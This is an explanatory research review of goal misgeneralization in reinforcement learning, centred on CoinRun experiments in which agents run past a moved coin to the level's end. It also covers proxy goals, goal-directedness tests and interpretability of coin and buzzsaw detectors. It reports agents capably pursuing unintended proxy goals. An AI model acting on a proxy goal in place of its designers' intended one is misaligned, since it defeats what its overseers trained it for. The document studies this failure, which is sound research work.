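# Which feature an agent's goal attaches to: small reinforcement learning experiments and what they show about pretrained networks

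## Why a reward can leave an agent's goal undetermined

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training increases the total reward the agent collects. The designer chooses a reward to represent what the agent should achieve, but training uses only the numbers, and two different achievements can earn the same numbers in every training situation. The agent may then learn a goal that the designer did not intend, and the designer cannot detect this from the training score.

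Researchers study the problem in small games because they can change one feature of a game at a time. A feature here is any property of what the agent observes or does, such as a colour, shape, position or direction of movement.

### How the agents learn

The agent's policy is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. In these studies the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, and the observation is usually the picture on the game's screen. Most of the agents have a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The policy output is called the actor. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it brings more reward, or a more promising next state, than the critic estimated, and less likely if the result is worse than estimated.

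Most of the studies train their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent plays for a while with its current policy, then the algorithm makes several passes over the collected experience, adjusting the weights each time, and the two steps repeat. Repeated passes can change the policy too much, so PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to move their ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without any limit. Each update raises or lowers the probability of an action given a picture. The procedure doesn't refer to a goal, so any goal the finished agent seems to have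 is a by-product of a very large number of these updates.

Most of the games come from Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style environments. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it to test whether agents learn skills or memorize, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level at random, with its own layout, artwork and placement of objects. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and has 15 possible actions. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent on the first several, but tests on shuffled levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that generalized. With the usual random ordering, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

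### One coin, several goals

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. Suppose the coin is always against the right-hand wall, and consider three agents: one that heads for the coin, one that heads for the wall, and one that keeps moving right. In every training level they can all take the same route and collect the same 10 points, so the reward does not favor any of them over the others. Training on more levels of this kind would not change that, because the coin would still be against the right-hand wall however the layout varied.

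If the coin is moved to the middle of the level, the coin-seeker goes to it, while the wall-seeker and the right-mover keep running right. Distinguishing those two requires a further change, such as a wall that the agent can walk through. Reaching the wall and moving right are proxies for reaching the coin, which means that they coincide with it in training but can stop doing so later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the moved-coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that the trained agent generally ignored the coin.

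Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and point out that such a level never supplies a training signal against the proxy. They also prove that adding a few other levels may not be enough. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one training level in a hundred has its coin away from the wall, then a policy that ignores the coin everywhere has an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum. Real training stops short of the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01, it can still produce this policy. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so experiments are needed to find out how likely it is for a given network.

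A similar ambiguity was already known in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent and tries to infer what reward it is maximizing. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two forms of it. Representational unidentifiability, which they consider superficial, arises because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, leaves the best policies unchanged in all environments. Experimental unidentifiability, the form seen in the coin example, arises when two rewards both make the observed behaviour optimal but would make different behaviour optimal in another environment. More observation in the same environment does not help, but observation in new environments does, and Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely design the environments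 needs only a small number of them.

Langosco and colleagues draw the parallel themselves, noting that goal misgeneralization can arise when the situations that would distinguish one goal from another appear only after training. The parallel is limited because an observer can leave open which reward is correct, whereas training produces one particular network, which will behave in some definite way when the coin moves.

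### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the designer trains with the "intended objective", and the reward that the agent appears to optimize in a new setting its "behavioural objective". Goal misgeneralization happens out of distribution, in situations of a kind that did not occur in training. The agent still acts capably but scores low, because its behavioural objective differs from the intended one. The name comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An earlier version of the Langosco paper called it "objective robustness failure", following Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Older discussions use that name.

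Shah and colleagues define the failure more broadly, for any learning system. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, and which one training finds depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. An agent that goes straight to the wrong corner and could not quickly learn to go anywhere else would not meet this requirement. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

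An agent can fail by losing its skills or by using them to pursue the wrong goal, and one agent did both in different tests. It moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. It loses reward for a wrong visit. In training, a scripted partner often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When its view of the world was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. When the partner took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its own past reward. It did worse than if it had done nothing or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

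Robust skills and robust objectives are not always easy to tell apart. In a comment under *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, one reader expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model size, and doubted that the two would separate clearly. That doubt seems fair for an agent that goes back and forth between the coin and the wall.

A badly specified reward is a different fault, and the agent's score distinguishes the two. If the designer had rewarded distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would get full reward for behaviour that nobody wanted. With the reward on the coin, the same run gets none. The reward was correct, but the training levels did not contain enough information to identify the goal behind it. Outside games the distinction can blur, since a designer who never thought about an unusual situation may also have written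 a reward that is wrong there.

### When a proxy is likely to win

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations. An agent that has memorized sequences of moves, as those of Cobbe and colleagues did on their fixed levels, has no general skill to apply to the wrong goal. Second, there must be a proxy that tracks the intended objective in training and stops tracking it afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every practical task calls for varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. But even when both hold, an agent may still learn the intended goal of reaching the coin. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others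 when the data permit many.

There are two reasons to expect this bias to favour proxies. A proxy may rest on features that are simpler or that the network picks up more readily. For example, an agent can keep moving right without recognizing coins at all. A proxy may also be denser, meaning the agent encounters it more often and so gets more frequent guidance. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible. Food is a denser proxy because people eat far more often than they have children.

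Explaining a result by appeal to simplicity is easier than predicting one, because "simpler" has to mean simpler for a particular network, and that is hard to establish before training. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own framework, which allows for either goal but can't be used to predict which one the agent will learn.

### Is it pursuing anything?

Saying that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal is an interpretation of its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make this interpretation precise with a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some systems from their mechanism and others from their apparent aims. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does. The mechanism of the go-playing network AlphaGo is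 an enormous list of weights, so "it wants to win" is a much handier description. A thermostat fits either kind of description about equally well.

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a function that it optimizes does. The test takes a trajectory, the record of what the system saw and did, and computes two averages:

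- A, the probability of the trajectory for an agent pursuing a given reward, averaged over all candidate rewards;
- D, the probability of the trajectory for a given device, averaged over all candidate devices.

Each candidate counts according to a prior weight set in advance. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D). Some device fits any behaviour, but there are so many devices, about 10^14 deterministic ones in Orseau and colleagues' small grid, that each has a tiny prior weight. A short list of goals therefore gets a higher total than the devices if one of the goals makes the observed moves likely. Langosco and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization when test reward is low and A exceeds D on average. The calculation also gives a probability for each candidate reward, and so a best guess at the behavioural objective.

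They checked the test on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of trajectory. In the two middle columns, a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log A | −log D | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it happens on a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
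| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula therefore classifies the misgeneralizing behaviour as an agent's, but not the behaviour that has lost its skill. Langosco and colleagues scripted all four behaviours, so the check shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly but gives no evidence about trained networks. The list of candidate goals also included the square to which the misgeneralizing trajectories lead from the start. In a real application, someone has to draw up that list and weight it, which is generally hard, and the sums become intractable in large environments. For their CoinRun and maze agents, Langosco and colleagues proposed a behavioural objective after watching the agents act, and they acknowledge that other objectives might fit.

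Later measures ease some of these difficulties. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a policy by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming that it optimizes a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. No such measure can solve the coin problem by itself, because a policy gets the same score for both goals on levels where reaching the coin and reaching the wall amount to the same thing.

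### What to ask of each experiment

An experiment on a trained agent should first identify which feature the agent's goal attached to. "It learned the wrong goal" is too coarse, since an agent that misses the coin may be pursuing the wall, the right-hand side of the level, or something nobody has thought to vary.

Moving an object and watching the agent shows which of the tested features governs its behaviour, but not how the network represents those features. Looking inside the network or altering its internal values can address that second question, though these methods have their own uncertainties. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how often it happens when no one sets out to produce it.

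Where the reward leaves the goal open, retraining an agent with a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the network's initial weights) might lead to a different goal. Changing the order of the training tasks might do the same. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that maze agents had largely consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training, and that these preferences depended on what the agents had trained on earlier. A result from one agent may therefore hold for the algorithm, for that order of training, or only for that agent.

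## CoinRun: an agent that runs right past the coin

CoinRun is older than the rest of Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as a much simpler relative of platform games such as Sonic. Each level has a single coin, always at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent reaches the coin, hits an obstacle and dies, or has played for 1,000 time steps. The designers wanted a game that existing algorithms could master, and with enough training levels and enough training time, their agents learned a nearly optimal policy for all levels.

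The coin's fixed place is therefore part of the standard game, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to add a misleading cue. They trained agents on standard levels and tested them on levels with the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network had no memory and received one frame at a time, so its actions depended only on the current frame.

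On the training levels, the agents reliably reached the coin. On the test levels, they still got past the enemies and obstacles but continued to the right-hand end, often leaving the coin behind. Langosco and colleagues report that this behaviour was consistent across ten seeds.

Nothing in training separated the coin from the end of the level, so it may seem unfair to call this a failure. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) raise this objection themselves in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the study, and reply that the lack of separating evidence is exactly what makes the problem hard. On that view, the experiment mainly shows what a designer gets when the training levels don't indicate whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level.

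### Coins collected by accident

An agent can collect a misplaced coin without aiming for it, because a character that crosses the whole level from left to right will run or jump into some coins on the way. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and used that rate as the baseline for an agent that ignores the coin.

The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, even when every training level had its coin at the end. The study's statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is therefore slightly too strong, because seeing a coin changed what happened in at least some episodes. The comparison doesn't show how. The agent may have sometimes steered towards the coin, or the unfamiliar sight of a coin in mid-level may have altered its jumps and happened to produce more contacts.

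Shah and colleagues ran the same check on their own agents and found that average reward was nearly identical whether the coin was visible or invisible. They used a different algorithm and network, and they compared rewards instead of counting misses, so both results can be right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent did little better than random rightward movement. If the sight of the coin attracts these agents at all, the attraction is too weak to explain most of the coins they collect.

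### Random coins in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents on mixtures of levels. Most levels kept the coin at the end, and a small share had it at random. The 2021 version used shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 per cent, and the chart in the 2022 version extends to 20 per cent. For each agent they counted two kinds of failure:

- failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level;
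- goal misgeneralization, in which the character misses the coin and gets to the end.

Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further. One reader of the 2021 chart estimated that the 2 per cent share reduced it by about a factor of three.

The effect is surprisingly large given how weak the incentive is. At the 2 per cent setting, an agent that ignores every coin loses at most 2 per cent of the available reward, and in practice less, because it hits some of the misplaced coins by accident. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows training to stop at such an agent, but in CoinRun PPO mostly did not stop there. With 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is about 2,000 levels in which running to the wall can fail, and the agent replays levels many times over 200 million steps.

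The same reader noticed that in the 2021 chart, the agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. That version counted both goal failures and capability failures on the test levels. One possible explanation is that reaching a coin in an awkward place takes more skill than running to the right, so some goal failures become capability failures. The 2022 version counts capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, so that count mostly excludes difficult coin positions.

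The sweep is evidence about training, but only weak evidence about generalization to something new. An agent trained on the 2 per cent mixture has already seen levels like those in the test, and Langosco and colleagues note that this is the only experiment where they broke their rule of keeping test environments out of training. The sweep also required a designer who already knew which feature to vary.

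Abdel Sadek and colleagues later varied the share of such levels in other small games. They also scored each agent on the proxy goal, without training on that score, to confirm that low reward came mainly from pursuing the proxy and not from lost skill. The CoinRun sweep handles this by sorting failures into two kinds.

### A replication with a different kind of variety

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in the same game but changed nearly everything else. They trained the agent with V-MPO, an alternative to PPO, and gave its network a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. They used almost 100 million generated levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues, and averaged results over 10 seeds and 1,000 test episodes.

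When the coin was always at the end in training, the outcome was the same. With the coin in the middle of a test level, the agent typically ignored it, went to the end and scored low. This repeated result shows that the failure does not depend on PPO, a network without memory, or a shortage of levels. The test episodes in *coinrun videos*, which Shah and colleagues chose at random, show the agent still dodging monsters and obstacles, reaching the end of the level, and staying there until time runs out with a reward of zero.

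They then widened the range of coin positions in training. A program picked a horizontal position for the coin, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. In one condition the coin could appear only in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and the agent trained this way collected coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin a long way in a few levels, whereas Shah and colleagues moved it a short way in many. They placed it at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the level's length with equal probability, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of training levels. Their result is the stronger evidence that the agent's goal had changed, because the test included coins near the start and in the middle, where no training level had rewarded the agent for taking one. An agent that had learned to run to the last fifth of the level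 and search there would have run past those coins, and this agent did not.

Even so, the test is easy in one respect. The character walks from left to right, so a coin in the middle of the level is on the way to the last fifth, and the agent only has to respond when the coin comes into view. The experiment does not test whether the agent would turn back for a coin it had already passed.

### The wall or the direction

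Moving the coin shows that the coin was not the agent's main goal, but not whether the goal was the wall or movement to the right. In 2021, Koch and colleagues described the proxy both as "reach the far right end of the level" and as "move right". By the 2022 version, the team had run two experiments that distinguish between these goals, one on the critic and one on the actor.

To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from CoinRun levels and sorted them by where the character was (at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or past the end) and by whether a coin was visible. The coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimate at any stage, though it should have raised the estimate if the critic had tied reward to the coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle.

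Waiting time explains little of that rise. Training discounts a reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, and a typical character needed about 35 steps to reach the wall, so ten points at the wall are worth 10 × 0.999³⁵, or about 9.7, at the start of the run. The higher estimate at the end probably reflects the hazards that the character no longer has to survive, and the critic has to detect the end of the level to account for this.

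Langosco and colleagues also made saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each pixel affects the critic's output. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They conclude from this that the wall appears to matter more, but the coin may still matter somewhat.

To test the actor's goal, they changed the game so that the character could walk through the end wall into the space behind it. An actor whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, while one whose goal was to move right should carry on. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

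In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin lies in training. The actor then walked on into places that the critic rated lower. If both had learned the same proxy, the actor would have stayed where the estimate was highest. Its behaviour fits "move right", while the critic's output fits "be at the wall".

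The actor can disagree with the critic even though it learns from the critic's estimates, because no training level has any space behind the wall. In training, moving right is therefore the same as moving towards the place the critic values most. Training doesn't distinguish the wall from the rightward direction, just as it doesn't distinguish the coin from the wall. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". After training, nothing corrects the disagreement, since the actor picks its moves from the picture and does not consult the critic's estimate.

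The actor and critic can disagree even though they share the layers that process the image, because each has separate layers after that. Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases in the two parts. The difference between their tasks may be enough to produce such biases. The critic must distinguish images close to the reward from those further away, and a tall wall is a convenient sign that the reward is near. The actor only needs to choose a good next move, which in CoinRun is nearly always some kind of move to the right.

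Repairing an agent's critic might not be enough to repair its behavior. Even if the critic had learned the true value of the coin, the actor could still have learned a proxy that matched the critic's estimates only in training.

The permeable wall is unfamiliar to both parts of the network. In training, touching the coin ends the level, so the character is hardly ever at the wall without a coin there, and never behind the wall. An actor that had learned to seek the wall might conceivably become confused on the far side, but it would be surprising if it never stopped in front of the wall or turned back in 114 attempts.

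### Does the agent "want to go right"?

Short accounts of the experiment usually give the agent a single goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent "learns 'go to the end of the level'", while others say its goal is to go right. Either phrase is a fair way to distinguish the agent's goal from seeking the coin. But as a description of what the network learned, "the end of the level" fits the critic better than the actor, and "go right" fits the actor better.

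Saying that the agent "wants" something claims more than the evidence supports. Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the network need not represent the goal or desire to pursue it. The CoinRun results support this kind of claim about behaviour. The description "moves right while avoiding hazards" predicts the agent's runs in new levels, including levels with a moved coin and a permeable wall, while "seeks the coin" does not.

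Other descriptions pass some of the same tests. Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent could be described as navigating towards a tall, left-facing wall. That description fits every ordinary test level but fails at the permeable wall. "Go to the place where the coin used to be" also fails there, because the agent does not stop at that place.

Two other descriptions of the agent's behavior remain possible. It may be heading for the rightmost place it can reach, or it may simply be choosing rightward moves, jumping or pausing when something is in the way. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, which fits both. A level whose only route doubled back to the left would distinguish them, because an agent heading for the rightmost place would take the detour, while one that only chose rightward moves would get stuck. The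 difference affects whether "goal" is the right word, since an agent that takes a detour is adjusting its means to an end, and a habit of moving right requires no end. The agent does time its jumps around moving enemies in levels it has never seen. This counts against the habit reading, because a rule that reproduced its play would have to be much longer than "press right".

Jacob Hilton, who had earlier studied the inside of a CoinRun network with colleagues, commented on the forum post that presented the 2021 results. He had "no doubt" that reaching the end of the level describes the agent's aim better than reaching the coin does. This is a judgement about which description best fits the agent's behaviour, and it leaves open whether the aim is to reach the end or to move right, which the 2021 experiments had not yet separated.

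Most of Hilton's comment concerned a different part of the post. The team had taken the network published by Hilton and colleagues, confirmed that it also ran past the coin, and looked for the features that raised its critic's estimate. The coin generally no longer seemed to raise that estimate on the moved-coin levels. Hilton pointed out that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so more than the coin's position had changed. The team had also used the moved-coin levels both to select the network's most important features and to measure what those features contributed. A coin feature could therefore have kept some influence but been left out of the selection. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the altered ones.

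These objections do not affect the behavioural result, but they bear on whether an agent that runs past a coin has registered it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that a PPO-trained CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

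## What CoinRun networks encode about coins and hazards

When an agent runs past a coin, its network may contain no information about the coin, or it may contain information that doesn't affect the agent's moves. The runs look the same in both cases. A network encodes a feature if its activations carry information about that feature, and uses the feature if that information affects its output. The agent pursues the feature if the output also moves it towards the feature. For example, a competent CoinRun agent has to encode and use information about buzzsaws, which are stationary obstacles that kill the character, but it does not pursue them.

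Trinh and colleagues concluded that the coin is missing. This seems to conflict with earlier work by Jacob Hilton and four colleagues, who found a coin detector inside a CoinRun network in 2020.

### Finding the detectors

Hilton and colleagues trained a small network with PPO for about 2 billion time steps on ordinary levels. It had five convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in the image, followed by fully connected layers. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

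The team concentrated on the third convolutional layer and calculated how much each activation there contributed to the critic's output. Since the coin is the only reward, this output amounts to an estimated probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay. Their method, integrated gradients, scales all the layer's activations up together from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the output along the way. If A is the list of activations and F is what the rest of the network computes from them, activation i contributes

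A_i × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂A_i)(αA) dα.

The contributions add up to F(A) − F(0), the network's actual estimate minus the estimate it would give if every activation in the layer were zero.

Each frame yields a contribution for every channel at every position, which is too much to read. The team therefore compressed the contributions from a few thousand frames with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as a sum of a few patterns. The patterns contain no negative numbers, so they cannot cancel each other out. The team stored negative contributions separately, as positive numbers. Each pattern was a weighted mix of channels, usually dominated by one. To label a pattern, the team looked at the patches of screen where it responded most strongly.

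A breakdown of the layer into four patterns gave detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and characters moving right. A finer breakdown, based on the activations themselves, added detectors for walls, the ends of platforms, and the edges of boxes. These labels are approximate. The coin pattern also responded to a marker in the corner of the screen that indicates the character is moving right at full speed. Hilton later noted that another pattern often responded to platforms without buzzsaws, although all its strongest examples contained buzzsaws.

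The detectors also made mistakes. In one frame, the critic's estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background set off the coin detector. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the crouching character set off the buzzsaw detector. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The first suggests that something resembling a coin can raise the critic's estimate, but the shape was next to a wall, as every coin is in training, so the wall may have contributed.

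Hilton and colleagues explain why it is hard to separate the coin's contribution from the long wall's. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the result would be much the same. A positive contribution from the coin on ordinary levels is therefore little evidence of how the critic would respond to a coin on its own.

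### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To check their interpretation of the detectors, the team edited the network's weights. If v is the vector of channel weights that defines the buzzsaw pattern, the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes the component of any activation vector along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Multiplying P into the next layer's weights stops that layer from responding to the pattern. The team did the same for left-moving enemies and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

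| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and hardly changed the rate of other failures. Removing the pattern for left-moving enemies also led to more collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The team had found these detectors through the critic's output, but the edits changed how the agent moved, so the actor relied on the detectors too.

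The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, so the edit caused only about two-fifths of the extra failures that full blindness would cause. Further editing raised this to about half before it began to harm the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. It could also have several ways of detecting coins, so failing to find a clear coin detector in one place does not prove that the network has none.

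The team made these edits for two hazards but not for the coin. The buzzsaw result shows that the agent used its buzzsaw detector, but the evidence on the coin detector concerns only the critic's estimate.

### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found that the third layer had far more features a person could name than any other layer. Most of these features corresponded to objects, and CoinRun's level generator randomizes how objects are arranged. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Without enough diversity, a network can memorize the data, so training doesn't push it to form general features. The team is less confident in the "if" part, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

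To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks at each of seven settings for the number of training levels. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network, judging whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its contribution to the critic's estimate made sense. The table shows averages for five of the seven settings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
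|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

In the network trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. The estimate depended on irrelevant background objects.

The ratings were subjective. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable, while the other judged only 8.75 per cent interpretable. The researchers were not told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the critic's estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

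CoinRun varies where the buzzsaws are but always puts the coin by the end wall. If the hypothesis is right, training would encourage a network to detect buzzsaws in many surroundings but do little to encourage it to detect a coin away from the wall. The analysis of this network by Koch and colleagues fits that expectation. When the coin was moved, they no longer found a single coin pattern. Coins appeared in several patterns, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the network seemed to detect them differently depending on context. Having a coin detector on ordinary levels did not make this network seek coins elsewhere.

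Hilton suggested two possible reasons why a coin might contribute less to the critic's estimate after it has moved. The detector may respond less strongly, which would mean that the network encodes a misplaced coin poorly. Or the later layers may give the detector's response less weight, which would mean that the network encodes the coin but uses it less. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

### An agent that can ask for help

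Trinh and colleagues studied whether an agent with the wrong goal could avoid mistakes by asking a supervisor for help. They trained one agent with PPO on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played moved-coin levels with 1,000 different seeds. Whenever it requested help, the expert chose its action for that time step. Requests carried no penalty, so the study compared methods at equal rates of asking.

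Five methods measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. One had the agent request help when the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold, and another when the probabilities were widely spread. The agent collected more coins with each method than it did alone, and the methods did not differ significantly. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely requested help when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

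Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin. That would require the network to register the coin's absence, which fits poorly with their later conclusion that the network does not represent the coin. A simpler explanation is that the agent had almost no training in what to do at a wall without a coin.

The next two methods looked for unfamiliar situations with an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD. It learns to enclose representations of the training frames in as small a sphere as possible, then scores each new frame by its distance from the centre. One version used the screen image and did barely better than the uncertainty methods, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels. The other used activations from the agent's last layer before the output. It did better, but its requests did not correlate with the coin appearing in the middle of the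 level.

Requesting help at random worked clearly better than the uncertainty methods and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in a level, when the expert can still guide the character to the coin. Timing requests well is also difficult in other environments. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods across 19 environments and found that no method was consistently best and that a substantial gap remained to the best possible policies. Badly timed requests are therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a particular feature.

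Trinh and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used PPO to train two controllers on the moved-coin levels themselves. At each step, a controller decided whether the agent or the expert should act. One controller received the screen image, and the other received the agent's penultimate-layer activations. Both did far better than the other methods and also outperformed the expert playing alone.

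The controller given the image asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given the agent's activations asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were, so that the expert could choose the jump. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations do not capture the coin, and that PPO fails to capture anything not immediately relevant to reward.

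The results do not fully establish that the penultimate activations lack information about the coin. Asking near ledges worked very well, so the second controller would have gained little from that information even if the activations contained it. PPO may have learned to use ledges as a proxy, just as the original agent learned to move right although the coin was on its screen. The comparison between the controllers is more informative. The controller given the image did respond to the coin, which suggests that the coin is harder to read from the penultimate activations than from the pixels.

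### Absent or unused

Both studies may be right, because the same network could detect a coin in its middle layers and lose the information by the end. Hilton's coin detector is in the middle of the network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers between it and the output. Trinh and colleagues examined the last layer before the output, where training does little to preserve information that does not affect the network's actions or estimates. The studies also differ in that Hilton's network played the original game with coins in their usual place, while Trinh and colleagues used the Procgen version and moved the coins.

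Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimate, but this too concerns whether the network uses the coin, not whether it encodes it. More recent work does not settle whether the coin is encoded. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five CoinRun agents, but the model it used to study their representations was trained on game frames, not on the agents' activations.

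A more direct test would train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a layer's activations whether a coin is on screen. The levels would need coins in random places, since otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the end wall. The test would also need a control, because an early layer may simply pass on the pixels that show the coin. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* uses a suitable one, comparing probes on an agent's activations with probes on the raw observation. Probing each CoinRun layer this way could show where information about the coin becomes easier or harder to read.

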